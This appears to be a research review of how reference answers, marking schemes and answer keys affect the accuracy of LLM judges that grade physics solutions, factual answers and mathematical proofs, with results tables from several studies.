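Estimation questions have a wider range of acceptable answers. One asks roughly how many books fit in a library with 3,500 m² of floor space, shelves eight high and corridors 1.5 m wide, if each book is 4 cm thick. The official answer is 600,000. The question does not give the depth or arrangement of the shelves. Double-sided shelves 50 cm deep would hold about 700,000 books, and single-sided shelves 25 cm deep would hold about 400,000. Human markers accepted the candidate's answer as reasonable, but the judges rejected it, along with some sound explanations of physical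 processes that used unexpected wording.

Yeadon and colleagues suggest that a solution can make such errors more common by giving the judge a narrow template. This explanation applies only to judges given a solution, since a blind judge has no 9.4 to match. Three extra cases out of 1,151 could also easily be due to chance.

The 652 answers that human markers gave full marks are a better test. The committee withheld 7.9% of the marks on these answers when marking blind and 8.4% when given the correct solution, so the solution did not help it recognise fully correct work. All the improvement came from the other 499 answers, where the solution made the committee much better at catching faults. The published figures imply that its error on those answers fell from about 0.19 to 0.08.

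### Fully correct answers that scored zero

With false solutions, the judges withheld between 29% and 60% of the marks on those 652 answers. The team highlights five questions worth more than one mark, including multi-step calculations, derivations and data interpretation. On each, all five judges gave zero to an answer that the humans had marked as fully correct. Even a marker who trusted the false solution could have given some credit for valid working.

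These five cases are only the most striking ones. Across all the questions, the committee's errors under false solutions have a second peak at 0.8 to 1.0 of the available marks, where nearly every judge gave no marks to a correct answer.

The unanimity also weakens the team's proposed safeguard of having a human check the answers on which judges disagree most. The safeguard works well for blind marking, where checking the 20% of answers with the most disagreement would cover 59% of the committee's total error. But when five judges share a false solution and all give zero, there is no disagreement to prompt a human check.

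### The prompts and the missing working

The prompt with a solution told the judge to mark by comparison, to "be strict about what earns credit", and to credit an alternative correct method if it was "clearly correct". These instructions conflict when the solution is false. A candidate who gets the right result by the standard method is not using an alternative method, so a judge could reasonably take the prompt to require a zero. Some of the damage therefore comes from the judge deferring to the solution as instructed. Unlike the prompt in *No Free Labels*, however, this one did not state that the solution was always correct.

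The blind prompt did not tell the judge to be strict. A stricter judge accepts fewer wrong answers and rejects more correct ones. The unanimous errors follow this pattern, so some of the asymmetry may come from the prompt wording.

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of strict wording on the marking of a university computer-vision exam worth 35 points. Telling three small and mid-sized models that they were a "HARSH teaching assistant" changed their average error by less than two points. Adding two rules, to award the minimum defensible score and to give no partial credit for tasks that did not run correctly, raised their average error above 20 points. GPT-5.5's error rose only from 2.4 to 4.4 with the full harsh wording. Durham's instruction was milder, so it probably had a smaller effect, but the Durham experiment did not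 measure it. The comparison between correct and false solutions avoids this problem because both used the strict prompt.

The judges also had to output a mark with no written working. The Durham team tested whether reasoning would help, using two DeepSeek models.

| Judge | Blind | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, mark only | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, told to reason step by step | 0.108 | 0.066 | 0.253 |
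| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.391 |

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the error in every condition, but a false solution still more than doubled it compared with blind marking. DeepSeek-Reasoner, which reasons internally before it answers, was the best of the three models in blind marking but the worst with a false solution. The team suggests that the model may have used its reasoning to compare the candidate's answer with the solution in more detail.

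### Newer candidates and shared errors

The corrupted solutions, like the edited references in *No Free Labels*, contained errors that candidates were unlikely to share. A follow-up by some of the same researchers tests shared errors directly, using candidates much stronger than GPT-3.5.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions. This produced 237 solutions in numbered steps. Physicists labelled most of them, a debate between two language models supplied a second set of labels, and the lead author settled the disagreements. The judges had to decide whether a solution contained a false step and, if so, name the first one. The only reference in their prompt was a final answer, described as "known correct". The prompt also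 included a warning that the task was more than checking whether the final answers matched.

The team then took 50 correct solutions and replaced the reference answer for each with a wrong answer from another model, leaving the solutions unchanged. The share of solutions flagged as faulty rose by an average of 58 percentage points across seven judges. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge marked a valid step in the middle of the reasoning as the error, rather than the conclusion.

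For 82 solutions with wrong answers, the team gave the judges the candidate's own wrong answer as the known correct one. The share of these solutions that judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer, and 39 points lower than when blind. Stronger judges were just as vulnerable. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the faulty solutions when blind and 19% with the matching false answer.

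In 177 cases, the judge had already identified the exact first false step when marking blind. It passed only two of those solutions when given the true answer, but 98 when given the matching false answer. The false answer stopped the judges from reporting errors they could evidently find, although a judge has some reason to trust an answer that its prompt describes as correct.

This can happen even when no experimenter supplies a false solution. While preparing the questions, the team closely examined 99 of the exam's physics items and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or made no physical sense. A candidate whose answer contains the same mistake as one of these official answers would benefit in the same way.

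Even a correct final answer has limited value for checking reasoning. It helped judges flag solutions with wrong conclusions, but there was no sign that it helped with the 24 solutions that reached the right conclusion despite a false step. The share of those that judges flagged fell by about 8 percentage points, though the margin of error includes no change.

### Evidence from real students

The candidate answers in both physics experiments came from language models. Students make different mistakes and may use methods that a model would not produce.

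In *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI*, Chen, Chow and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet mark 50 submissions from an electrical engineering course at the University of Melbourne. Without seeing a reference solution, the judge answered 71 yes/no questions that the researchers had based on the method taught in lectures, such as whether the student had proved a particular property. It answered 92.5% of them correctly, compared with 93.8% and 86.8% for two human markers working alone.

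The researchers traced 13.2% of the grading errors to valid approaches that their marking questions did not cover. Another 7.5% occurred when the judge rejected a correct result written in a different form. One student wrote a complex number as 0.25∠−90°, meaning a size of 0.25 at an angle of −90 degrees. The marking question gave it as −j/4, which is the same number. The judge identified the two as equivalent but still marked the answer wrong.

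These percentages represent very few cases. With ten students per exercise, the 71 questions required 710 judgments. About 53 of these were wrong, including seven that involved unanticipated approaches and four that involved equivalent forms. The human markers also found that the questions did not fit some unusual solutions, so the marking scheme was partly responsible. Nearly half the errors were differences of interpretation, such as whether a student had implied a step without writing it down.

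In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), the judge had the instructor's solution and sometimes marked students down for taking a very different approach. It agreed with graduate teaching assistants on the quality of a solution 67% of the time, while graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed with each other 87% of the time. Sensitivity to the instructor's method was one reason for the gap, but the judge also treated minor errors more harshly and expected students to spell out steps that the course allowed them to skip.

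Two other studies removed the reference from a working marking system. *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Perš, Muhovič and colleagues, 2026) used a handwritten electronics quiz at the University of Ljubljana. With a text version of the lecturer's solution, GPT-5.2's marks were on average 0.2 points out of 100 higher than the lecturer's. Without any reference they were 6.4 points higher, and their average distance from the lecturer's marks rose from 7.8 to 10.2 points. Gemini 3 Pro's marks were 0.3 points too high with the text solution and 8.0 without a reference. A scan of the handwritten solution helped GPT-5.2 less than the text version did, leaving its marks 4.0 points too high. The study covered a single three-question quiz in a course with about 15 students, and one lecturer's marks were the only standard.

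Habibullah and colleagues found the same direction of change in a much larger sample of 570 computer-vision exams, each marked by two humans. With the reference solution, Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model, marked 1.8 points out of 35 too low on average. Without it, the model marked 3.3 points too high, and its average error rose by about 0.8 points. The results from Durham, Ljubljana and this exam are all consistent with references making judges harsher, which is useful when judges would otherwise be too generous.

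The same reference can make a judge that is already too harsh less accurate. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B marked the computer-vision exam 7.4 points too low with the solution, and removing the solution reduced the model's average error by 3.1 points. The researchers call this "consistent with over-anchoring". On a machine-learning exam with 1,038 students, however, the model was among the best of the 17 open models tested, and removing the solution increased its error by 0.16 points.

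## Factual questions with incomplete or swapped answer keys

Answer keys for factual questions usually have a milder flaw than the deliberately false solutions in the physics experiments. They contain only correct answers but leave some out. One key gave only the place where a river ends, although the question also asked for its source. A judge that compares a complete answer with such a key finds a mismatch. Factual questions also raise the opposite problem, because the judge often knows the answer from training and may overrule a key that differs from what it learned.

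### Right answers missing from the key

In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), an LLM judge that was given only the key graded 624 answers to short factual questions with a yes-or-no verdict. It accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 correct ones. In most of those rejections, the key was incomplete.

Some of the answers came from EVOUNA, an existing collection of answers from five systems, each labelled by whether it agrees with the key. Human annotators found 26 correct answers that EVOUNA had labelled as incorrect. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges with only the key scored these answers 0.291 to 0.339 on average, while judges with retrieved facts scored them 0.645 to 0.780. This shows that a judge with better information can often recognise a correct answer that the key leaves out. It doesn't show how common the problem is, because the 26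 answers were selected as cases where the key fails.

A key can also go out of date. One question asks for the largest city in Ohio, and the key lists Cleveland, which Columbus has since overtaken. The yes-or-no judge gave "Columbus" zero. Its prompt told it to accept "true alternative answers" but also to use only the evidence supplied, which was the key. Only one city can be the largest, so a judge that follows the second instruction has little choice but to reject Columbus. Some of these false rejections therefore result from the instruction to rely on the key.

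Feng and colleagues then built a grader, FactForm, that relies on the key only when the key supports the candidate. A language model first writes Wikipedia search queries from the question alone and condenses the results into a short note. The candidate answer therefore cannot influence the note, as with MT-Bench's stored references. The judge then compares the candidate with the key. If they match, the candidate gets full credit, minus a deduction if it also contains a serious error. If they don't match, the judge uses the note to grade the candidate, or its own knowledge if the note doesn't settle the question.

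The team tested FactForm on 998 new EVOUNA answers and had people label 400 of them. The annotators saw the question and the answer but not the key, and looked up the facts themselves, so their labels are a better check on the key than the human marks in the finance and physics experiments, where the markers could see the reference. The team estimates that about 30% of the answers labeled wrong in EVOUNA were correct, and about 4% of those labeled correct were wrong.

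| Grader | Average credit given to wrong answers | Average credit withheld from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no judge with the key | 0.027 | 0.198 |
| Five-point judge with the key | 0.071 | 0.161 |
| Judge with the key, any score from 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.169 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 |

Half the sampled answers were labeled wrong in EVOUNA, so all three judges with the key would probably withhold less credit in ordinary use. In the table, FactForm still withholds about half as much credit from correct answers as the other judges do, but it is no better at catching wrong ones.

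FactForm gives credit to a candidate who repeats an error in the key, and a loosely worded note can mislead its judge. On a question about which number on the Beaufort wind scale is a gale, the key was 8, but the note described gales as spanning 8 and 9, so FactForm accepted 9. It is also hard to improve on a complete and current key, and the simple yes-or-no judge was more accurate than FactForm on answers labeled correct in EVOUNA.

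The same fault appeared by accident in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about recordings. One answer key listed only one of the two properties mentioned in a recording, and every answer that named both failed until the team completed the key.

False rejections of this kind lower the scores of good models more than those of bad ones. If a judge rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones, a model that answers 90% of questions correctly will score 81.2%, and one that answers 40% correctly will score 37.2%. The better model loses almost nine points and the other less than three, so the measured gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 44.

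Wrong labels can also favour understated confidence. Feng and colleagues compared rules for turning a model's stated confidence into a probability that its answer is correct. Developers often choose the rule with the lowest Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the label (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). For one correct answer, the model's raw confidence was 1.00 and an adjusted rule gave 0.72. With the right label, the squared gaps are 0 and 0.08, so the raw confidence scores better. But exact text matching labelled the answer wrong, which made the squared gaps 1 and 0.52, so the adjusted rule scored better.

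In that sample, exact matching missed 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so all its errors were correct answers marked wrong. A system that used the rules exact matching selected, and gave only answers with a probability of at least 0.8, would withhold 57 more correct answers per 100 and only 8 more wrong ones. The effect was much smaller on a second set of questions, and LLM judges miss fewer correct answers than exact matching does.

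### Answers more specific than the key

Human graders usually have a convention for answers that are more or less detailed than the key. Under the guidelines in *Judging the Judges* (2024), a study of how well LLM judges agree with people, if the key is "December 20", then "December 20, in Paris" is correct if the extra detail is true, and "December" is incorrect because it is too vague.

An LLM judge may not apply such a convention unless its prompt contains one. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected 876 questions that the public had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency about fire-safety rules, along with the agency's official replies. GPT-4o answered the questions and judged its own answers, using the official replies as references. Two of the researchers also graded the answers for comparison.

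The judge agreed with them on 88.3% of the answers. It rejected answers they accepted in 10.8% of cases and accepted answers they rejected in 0.9%. Its false rejection rate was therefore 15%, and its false acceptance rate was about 3%.

In an appendix, the team attributes the false rejections mainly to short official replies, which the judge treated as the absolute standard, penalising more specific answers. In the published example, the question is whether fire detectors can be left out of any part of a vehicle ramp open to the outside air. The official reply is that the ramp may fall under an exemption for "barns" and other places where outside air flows through, and that the local fire station can advise on details. GPT-4o listed eight kinds of exempt location, including that one, but the judge rejected the answer even though the human graders accepted it.

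The judge's verdict has some basis, since most of the other exemptions, such as bathrooms and press factories, have little to do with ramps. The judge output only a 1 or a 0, so we can only guess at its reason. Elsewhere in the paper, the team describes a typical false rejection as a correct answer with too *little* detail. Both descriptions would fit a judge that expects the same level of detail as the reference, but one published example is not enough to show that this judge does.

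### Grading without a key

Removing an incomplete key doesn't solve the problem, because judges without a key tend to be too lenient. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they gave wrong answers too much credit when they had no reference answer. Adding one reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings. Where people had also graded the answers, the changes generally brought the judge closer to the human verdict, so most of them were corrections rather than anchoring.

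In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judge models rated answers to 5,000 prompts with no reference, and the ratings bunched near the top of the scale. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), which covers calculations about perovskite solar cells, two small judges could not reliably tell right answers from wrong ones without the answer key. With the key, the larger judge, Qwen3-14B, accepted 10.3% of wrong answers and rejected 16.6% of correct ones.

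These results are compatible with the 66 false rejections that Feng and colleagues counted. A judge can accept a plausible wrong answer when it has no reference, and can reject a right answer that an incomplete key omits. Which error matters more depends on the question. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and harms when it gives one of many. On 500 pairs of answers to factual questions, a judge with the reference had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers) of 0.919, compared with 0.645 for a judge with neither the reference nor a background text. Part of this gain arises because the correct answers in that test repeat the reference. The evidence of harm comes from summaries, where a reference led the judge to flag more correct sentences as errors, but under one of the two scoring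 methods the increase could have been due to chance.

### Swapping the key

The studies of incomplete keys look at judges that follow the key too closely. Lee and colleagues looked for judges that do not follow it closely enough, by replacing correct keys with false ones. They took up to 1,000 questions from each of four sets:

- NQ-Open, general questions that people typed into Google
- PopQA, mostly "who" questions
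- SciQ, school-level science questions
- FreshQA, questions sorted by how quickly their answers change

One question is who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, and the correct answer is Gianluigi Buffon. A random swap replaces that answer in the key with one of the same type from another question, in this case Joyce John II, who was not a footballer. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplies a believable wrong answer, such as the German goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. The team kept only plausible swaps that all thirteen judges had rejected when asked about them separately.

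GPT-4o then wrote two candidate answers as full sentences, one for each key. This gives four pairings, and the correct verdict in each is the one that agrees with the key.

| | Candidate names Buffon | Candidate names Joyce John II |
|---|---|---|
| **Original key: Buffon** | Accept | Reject |
| **Swapped key: Joyce John II** | Reject | Accept |

A judge's accuracy with each key is its average over the two candidates. The main measure is the gap between these two accuracies, which is near zero for a judge that follows whichever key it gets.

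The thirteen judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, three Llama models and seven Qwen models, two of which were "thinking" versions trained to reason before they answer. The prompt came from SimpleQA, a factual test by OpenAI, and defined a correct answer as one that contains the important information in the key. It included no instructions for when the key looked wrong.

The largest drops came from random swaps on SciQ. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Qwen-3-30B's from 98.6% to 49.3%. Accuracy dropped less for the thinking version of Qwen-3-30B, from 99.0% to 85.2%, and for GPT-5, from 97.6% to 95.3%. GPT-5 lost less than three points on every question set, although Lee and colleagues describe the drops as substantial for all judges.

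### What a score near 50% means

It would be easy to read GPT-4o's 49.8% as a judge ignoring the key and relying on its own knowledge. But a judge that did this would score close to zero. It would accept Buffon, which the swapped key makes a mistake, and reject Joyce John II, which is also a mistake by that key. If $R$ is the share of true answers that the judge rejects and $A$ is the share of key-matching answers that it accepts, its accuracy with the swapped key is

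$$\text{ACC}^s = \frac{R + A}{2}.$$

A judge scores 100% if it always follows the key ($R = A = 100\%$) and 0% if it uses only correct knowledge ($R = A = 0$). A score of 50% can come from rejecting both candidates, accepting both, or guessing. The team's results for each pairing show which of these happened in the random swaps on SciQ.

| Judge | Accuracy with swapped key | Rejects the true answer | Accepts the answer that matches the key |
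|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.8% | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 49.3% | 83.9% | 14.7% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 58.3% | 24.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 35.1% | 23.1% | 47.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 85.2% | 74.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 91.8% | 98.8% |

(The two components for the larger thinking model average 84.5%, slightly below its published accuracy.)

GPT-4o and Qwen-3-30B mostly rejected both candidates. They behaved as if an answer had to match the key and also be believable. Buffon didn't match the key, and Joyce John II wasn't believable. The small thinking model accepted most answers that met either condition. Qwen-2.5-72B came closest to relying on its own knowledge, but it still accepted almost half the answers that matched the false key.

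When the key was false, GPT-4o still failed candidates with the true answer 85.5% of the time. Its knowledge kept it from accepting nonsense but did little to help correct candidates.

That protection also weakened when the false key was believable. With plausible swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o accepted 60.5% of the answers that matched the false key, and GPT-5 accepted 99.8%. Both models had judged the same claims false when asked about them separately, so the key must have changed their verdicts. GPT-4o also rejected 93.7% of the true answers, slightly more than with random swaps.

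### When judges overrule the key

Lee and colleagues attribute the drops to parametric knowledge, and several of their comparisons support this. Swapping in a famous name such as Elizabeth II caused much larger drops than swapping in an obscure one such as Izumi Iimura. A model's knowledge of Elizabeth II is enough to rule her out as a goalkeeper for Italy, but it may have no information that rules out an obscure person. On FreshQA, judges followed swapped keys more closely for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change. The team thinks models have weaker knowledge of recent facts and so accept corrections more readily.

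Plausibility has a similar effect. On SciQ, GPT-4o's drop was 49 points with random swaps but only 22 with plausible ones. The drops were smaller on PopQA, where replacing one person's name with another still leaves a sensible answer to a "who" question, while a random swap on a science question may not make sense. Some of the judges' refusals may therefore be a response to nonsense in the prompt rather than to a conflict of facts.

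In another test, the team took questions where a judge's own answer differed from the original key and used the judge's answer as the new key. The gap in accuracy between the two keys almost disappeared. The team concludes that judges follow a key reliably when it agrees with their knowledge. But the original key disagreed with the judge's knowledge on these questions, so if any disagreement lowered accuracy, judges should have done much worse with the original key. More likely, the judge was unsure on these questions, or both answers were reasonable. For example, the original key for a word meaning the separation of church and state was "separationism", and GPT-4o answered "secularism".

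A judge that knows the answer can also be misled by a false reference. In the finance and maths experiment by Krumdick and colleagues, wrong references reduced the judge's agreement with human graders to a kappa of 0.22 on questions it had answered correctly itself and 0.24 on those it had answered wrongly. To find the error in those edited solutions, the judge would have had to redo the work, whereas a judge can tell at once that Joyce John II is not a goalkeeper.

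Larger models did not follow the key more closely. On NQ-Open with random swaps, Qwen-2.5's drop grew from 23.7 points at 7B to 30.4 at 32B. Training to reason made more difference, cutting Qwen-3-30B's drop from 28.9 points to 7.2.

The team also changed GPT-4o's prompt to try to make it follow the key. The table gives the remaining drop in accuracy on SciQ, in percentage points.

| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
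|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Forbids the use of outside knowledge | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Includes worked examples with swapped keys | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Asks for step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, majority of several runs | 65.4 | 11.8 |

The direct order helped most with random swaps, but most of the drop remained. Worked examples did not help. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop for plausible swaps and increased it for random ones.

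After a drop of 66.2 points, accuracy is at most 33.8%, so $R + A$ is at most 67.6%. Even if GPT-4o never accepted a key-matching answer, it must have accepted at least 32% of the true ones, up from 14.5% with the standard prompt. Reasoning made GPT-4o overrule the key more often. The team read 50 explanations from random swaps where the verdict followed the key without reasoning but not with it, and all 50 drew on outside knowledge. In one, the key gives Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* as Bing Russell, and GPT-4o responded that the key was wrong and the answer should be Shere Khan.

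### Should a judge follow a wrong key?

By Lee and colleagues' definition, GPT-4o made a mistake when it rejected Bing Russell, though most readers would say it was right. Scoring by the facts instead reverses every result with a swapped key. GPT-5's score on SciQ falls from 95.3% for following the key to 4.7% for judging the facts. GPT-4o scores about 50% either way. Qwen-2.5-72B, the worst of the six judges in the table at following the key, becomes the best with 64.9%.

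*Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite definition. Its judges listen to a recording and name the speaker's emotion or language, sometimes with a reference label in the prompt. The researchers treat the audio as the truth and the label as at most a hint, so they expect a good judge to ignore a wrong label.

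Gemini 3 Flash identified the emotion correctly in only 47% of recordings without a label. Given a wrong label, it repeated the label in 58% to 85% of cases, depending on where the label appeared in the prompt. It identified the language correctly every time without a label, and never repeated a wrong label. Park and colleagues count the emotion result as a failure and the language result as a success, while Lee and colleagues' definition would reverse both verdicts. But the behaviour fits Lee and colleagues' finding that the judges overruled the reference when they had strong evidence of their own.

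The audio experiment also shows how a test with only correct references can overstate a judge's ability. Gemini's accuracy on emotions rose to 96% when the prompt included the correct label. Anyone who saw only that figure might conclude that the model was good at recognising emotions.

Lee and colleagues argue that a judge should defer to the key because its job is to apply it. Facts change and differ between regions, and the person who maintains the key may know something the judge does not. South Korea replaced its fire-safety code in 2022, and Chae and colleagues report that models trained on older text, including GPT-4o, often give obsolete standards. A judge that trusted such knowledge over the agency's replies would mark up-to-date answers wrong. Deference also makes errors easier to repair, because correcting a wrong key fixes every candidate's grade. If judges sometimes overrule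 the key, the errors they make are hard to trace and vary from judge to judge.

Some datasets also contain deliberate falsehoods. To test whether a model answers from a passage or from memory, researchers may change a fact in the passage and write the key to match. A judge that grades against the real-world fact will mark answers that follow the passage as wrong.

The argument against having judges defer to the key is that keys contain errors, and people who use the scores generally want to know whether the answers are correct. The key for Ohio's largest city was out of date, and a judge that followed it failed the system that had answered correctly. Krumdick and colleagues therefore scored their judges against human verdicts on correctness, the same standard used in the physics experiments. If a judge always defers, a wrong key goes unnoticed because the verdicts look perfectly consistent.

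The two sides disagree less than their scoring suggests. When a fact has changed and the key is current, a judge meant to grade for truth should follow the key. When a passage contains an altered fact, the right answer is the one that fits the passage, provided the judge can see the passage. Lee and colleagues' questions had no altered passage to justify the swapped keys, so Joyce John II was still a wrong answer. Their experiment measures well how closely judges follow the key, but following a false key is useful only if the judge cannot tell it from a surprising true one.

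Judges seem somewhat able to tell the two apart, since they deferred more to the key on facts that change quickly, where a surprising key is more likely to be right. This helps little with altered passages, which often contradict stable facts. Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on examples where they must follow the key over their own knowledge. That would help with altered passages and current keys, but it would presumably also make judges more likely to accept errors in the key.

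A judge can also report the conflict instead of settling it. When Feng and colleagues tested earlier graders, 79% to 89% of the answers marked "cannot judge" were correct, although each grader marked at most 28 answers this way. Counting these answers as wrong would add to the false rejections, but having a person review them could recover correct answers and reveal bad keys. The speech researchers found their incomplete key by reading the cases where the judge and a human grader disagreed.

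## Mathematical proofs with more than one valid route

A reference proof is one of many correct proofs of a theorem, and another may share none of its steps. It therefore always leaves out correct answers, while an answer key for a factual question only sometimes does. The judge often cannot grade by comparing conclusions, because when the question states what to prove, every candidate ends with the same conclusion and only the argument can differ.

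### One theorem, two proofs

For any whole number $n$, $n^3 - n$ is a multiple of 6. One proof factorises the expression:

$$n^3 - n = (n-1)\,n\,(n+1).$$

The three factors are consecutive whole numbers, so at least one is even and one is a multiple of 3. Their product is therefore a multiple of both 2 and 3, and so of 6.

Another proof uses remainders. Whether $n^3 - n$ is a multiple of 6 depends only on the remainder when $n$ is divided by 6, so it is enough to check $n = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4$ and $5$. These give 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, which are all multiples of 6, so the claim holds for every $n$.

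Olympiad markers usually score a proof out of 7. A marking scheme drawn from the factorisation might look like this.

| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Factorises the expression | 2 |
| Shows that one factor is even | 2 |
| Shows that one factor is a multiple of 3 | 2 |
| Concludes that 6 divides the product | 1 |
| Only checks particular values of $n$ | 0 |

A judge that applies this scheme literally will give the remainder proof at most one point, because the proof contains no factorisation and its six small calculations look like checking examples, which earns nothing. To mark the proof fairly, the judge has to recognise that the six cases cover every whole number and together replace the first three steps in the scheme.

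Unfinished proofs are harder to grade. The scheme gives 4 points to a candidate who factorises and then shows only that one factor is even. Another candidate might check remainders 0 to 4 but forget 5. The scheme doesn't cover this case, and the judge can recognise that the proof is nearly finished only if it can identify how a remainder proof ends.

### Marking schemes drawn from the official solution

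*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) tested how well LLM judges mark olympiad proofs when given different kinds of help. It used 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a proof for every problem, and experts with competition experience marked the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. For the 41% of proofs marked by more than one expert, the marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

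Gemini 2.5 Pro used each problem's official solution to write a marking scheme. One scheme, for a USAMO problem about the roots of polynomials, gives two points for an argument from the pigeonhole principle (if there are more objects than boxes, two objects share a box) and two more for a lemma near the end. The official solution proves the lemma in two ways, and the scheme accepts either. But the official solution gives only one argument leading up to the lemma, and the scheme lists no other way to earn the pigeonhole points.

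The experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality, but noticed that partial credit usually followed the official solution. On a problem from another American olympiad, the model's schemes divided partial credit among the steps of that solution. The contest's own scheme based it on the strength of the bound the student had proved, which ties it much less to one route because students can prove a bound by any method. The team told the experts to use the schemes as a guide to the expected path and to credit valid alternatives.

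Six judges then marked the proofs with no reference, with only the official solution, with only the marking scheme, and with both the solution and the scheme. The table gives the mean absolute error in points, with the average over- or under-marking in brackets.

| Judge | Blind | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
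| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| o4-mini | 1.91 (+1.57) | 1.50 (+0.95) | 1.23 (+0.31) | 1.37 (+0.76) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.20 (+1.82) |

All six judges were too generous when marking blind, like most of the blind judges in the physics and factual experiments. The reference solution reduced every judge's error, but the scheme reduced it more. Both show the judge a correct argument, but the scheme also shows how much each part is worth, which matters a lot when most of the proofs are incomplete.

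Adding the solution to the scheme raised every judge's marks but reduced the error only for o3. The higher marks may come from a change in the prompt's wording rather than from the solution itself. Judges given only the scheme were instructed to follow it exactly, while for those given both, the prompt described the scheme as "advisory guidance, not a script".

With the reference solution and marking scheme, o3 gave high-quality proofs (5 to 7 points) an average of 0.8 points more than it did blind, without either. If references made judges reject good proofs that take another route, these proofs should have lost marks. When judging blind, o3 also over-marked proofs worth 0 to 2 points by 1.7 points. For example, it gave full marks to its own proof of a 2022 problem from the Putnam, a North American university contest. With the solution and scheme, it found that a central inequality fails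 for some values and gave the proof 1 point.

The gain for good proofs is an average, however, so proofs close to the official solution may have gained a lot while unusual ones lost a little. The team did not record which route each proof took.

### Rules for crediting other methods

The prompt with both the reference solution and the marking scheme contains several rules to protect alternative routes. It describes the reference as "not necessarily the only valid solution" and instructs the judge to prioritize mathematical validity, then any constraints in the problem, then the marking scheme, and finally the reference solution.

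If a proof uses a different valid method, the judge must match its steps to the checkpoints that play the same logical role and award those points. It must not deduct marks for a different order, a different lemma or a correct shortcut, or for omitting a step that the proof's method does not need. It may apply a penalty or a zero-credit rule only if the proof contains the fault that the rule penalizes.

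Under these rules, the remainder proof would earn the points for the first three steps, because its six cases establish divisibility by both 2 and 3. The zero-credit line for checking particular values does not apply, because it is meant for candidates who generalise from a few examples, and the remainder proof covers every case.

Ma and colleagues compared this flexible prompt with a strict one that required the judge to follow the scheme. Both prompts came with the same solution and scheme. The strict prompt still described the reference as one valid solution among others, so the comparison mainly tests the mapping rules. They measured rank agreement with Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of proofs the judge and the experts put in the same order.

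| Judge | Flexible: error | Rank agreement | Strict: error | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 (−0.01) | 0.50 | 1.10 (−0.30) | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 (+0.76) | 0.48 | 1.27 (+0.40) | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 (+0.63) | 0.53 | 1.23 (+0.32) | 0.48 |

The flexible rules made o3 more accurate and the other two judges less accurate. The team suggests that stronger models can reliably match other methods to the scheme, while weaker ones need firmer instructions. A simpler explanation fits the errors equally well. The strict prompt lowered all three judges' average marks by a similar amount, 0.3 to 0.4 points, which helped the two that were too generous and hurt o3, which was already about right.

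The rank agreement is more favourable to the flexible rules, since all three judges ordered the three proofs for a problem slightly better with the flexible prompt. A uniform cut in marks would not change the order, so the rules may do more than make judges lenient. They may, for example, lead judges to treat unusual proofs more fairly. But the gain was small (under 0.05), and o3's rank agreement varied by about 0.02 between identical runs.

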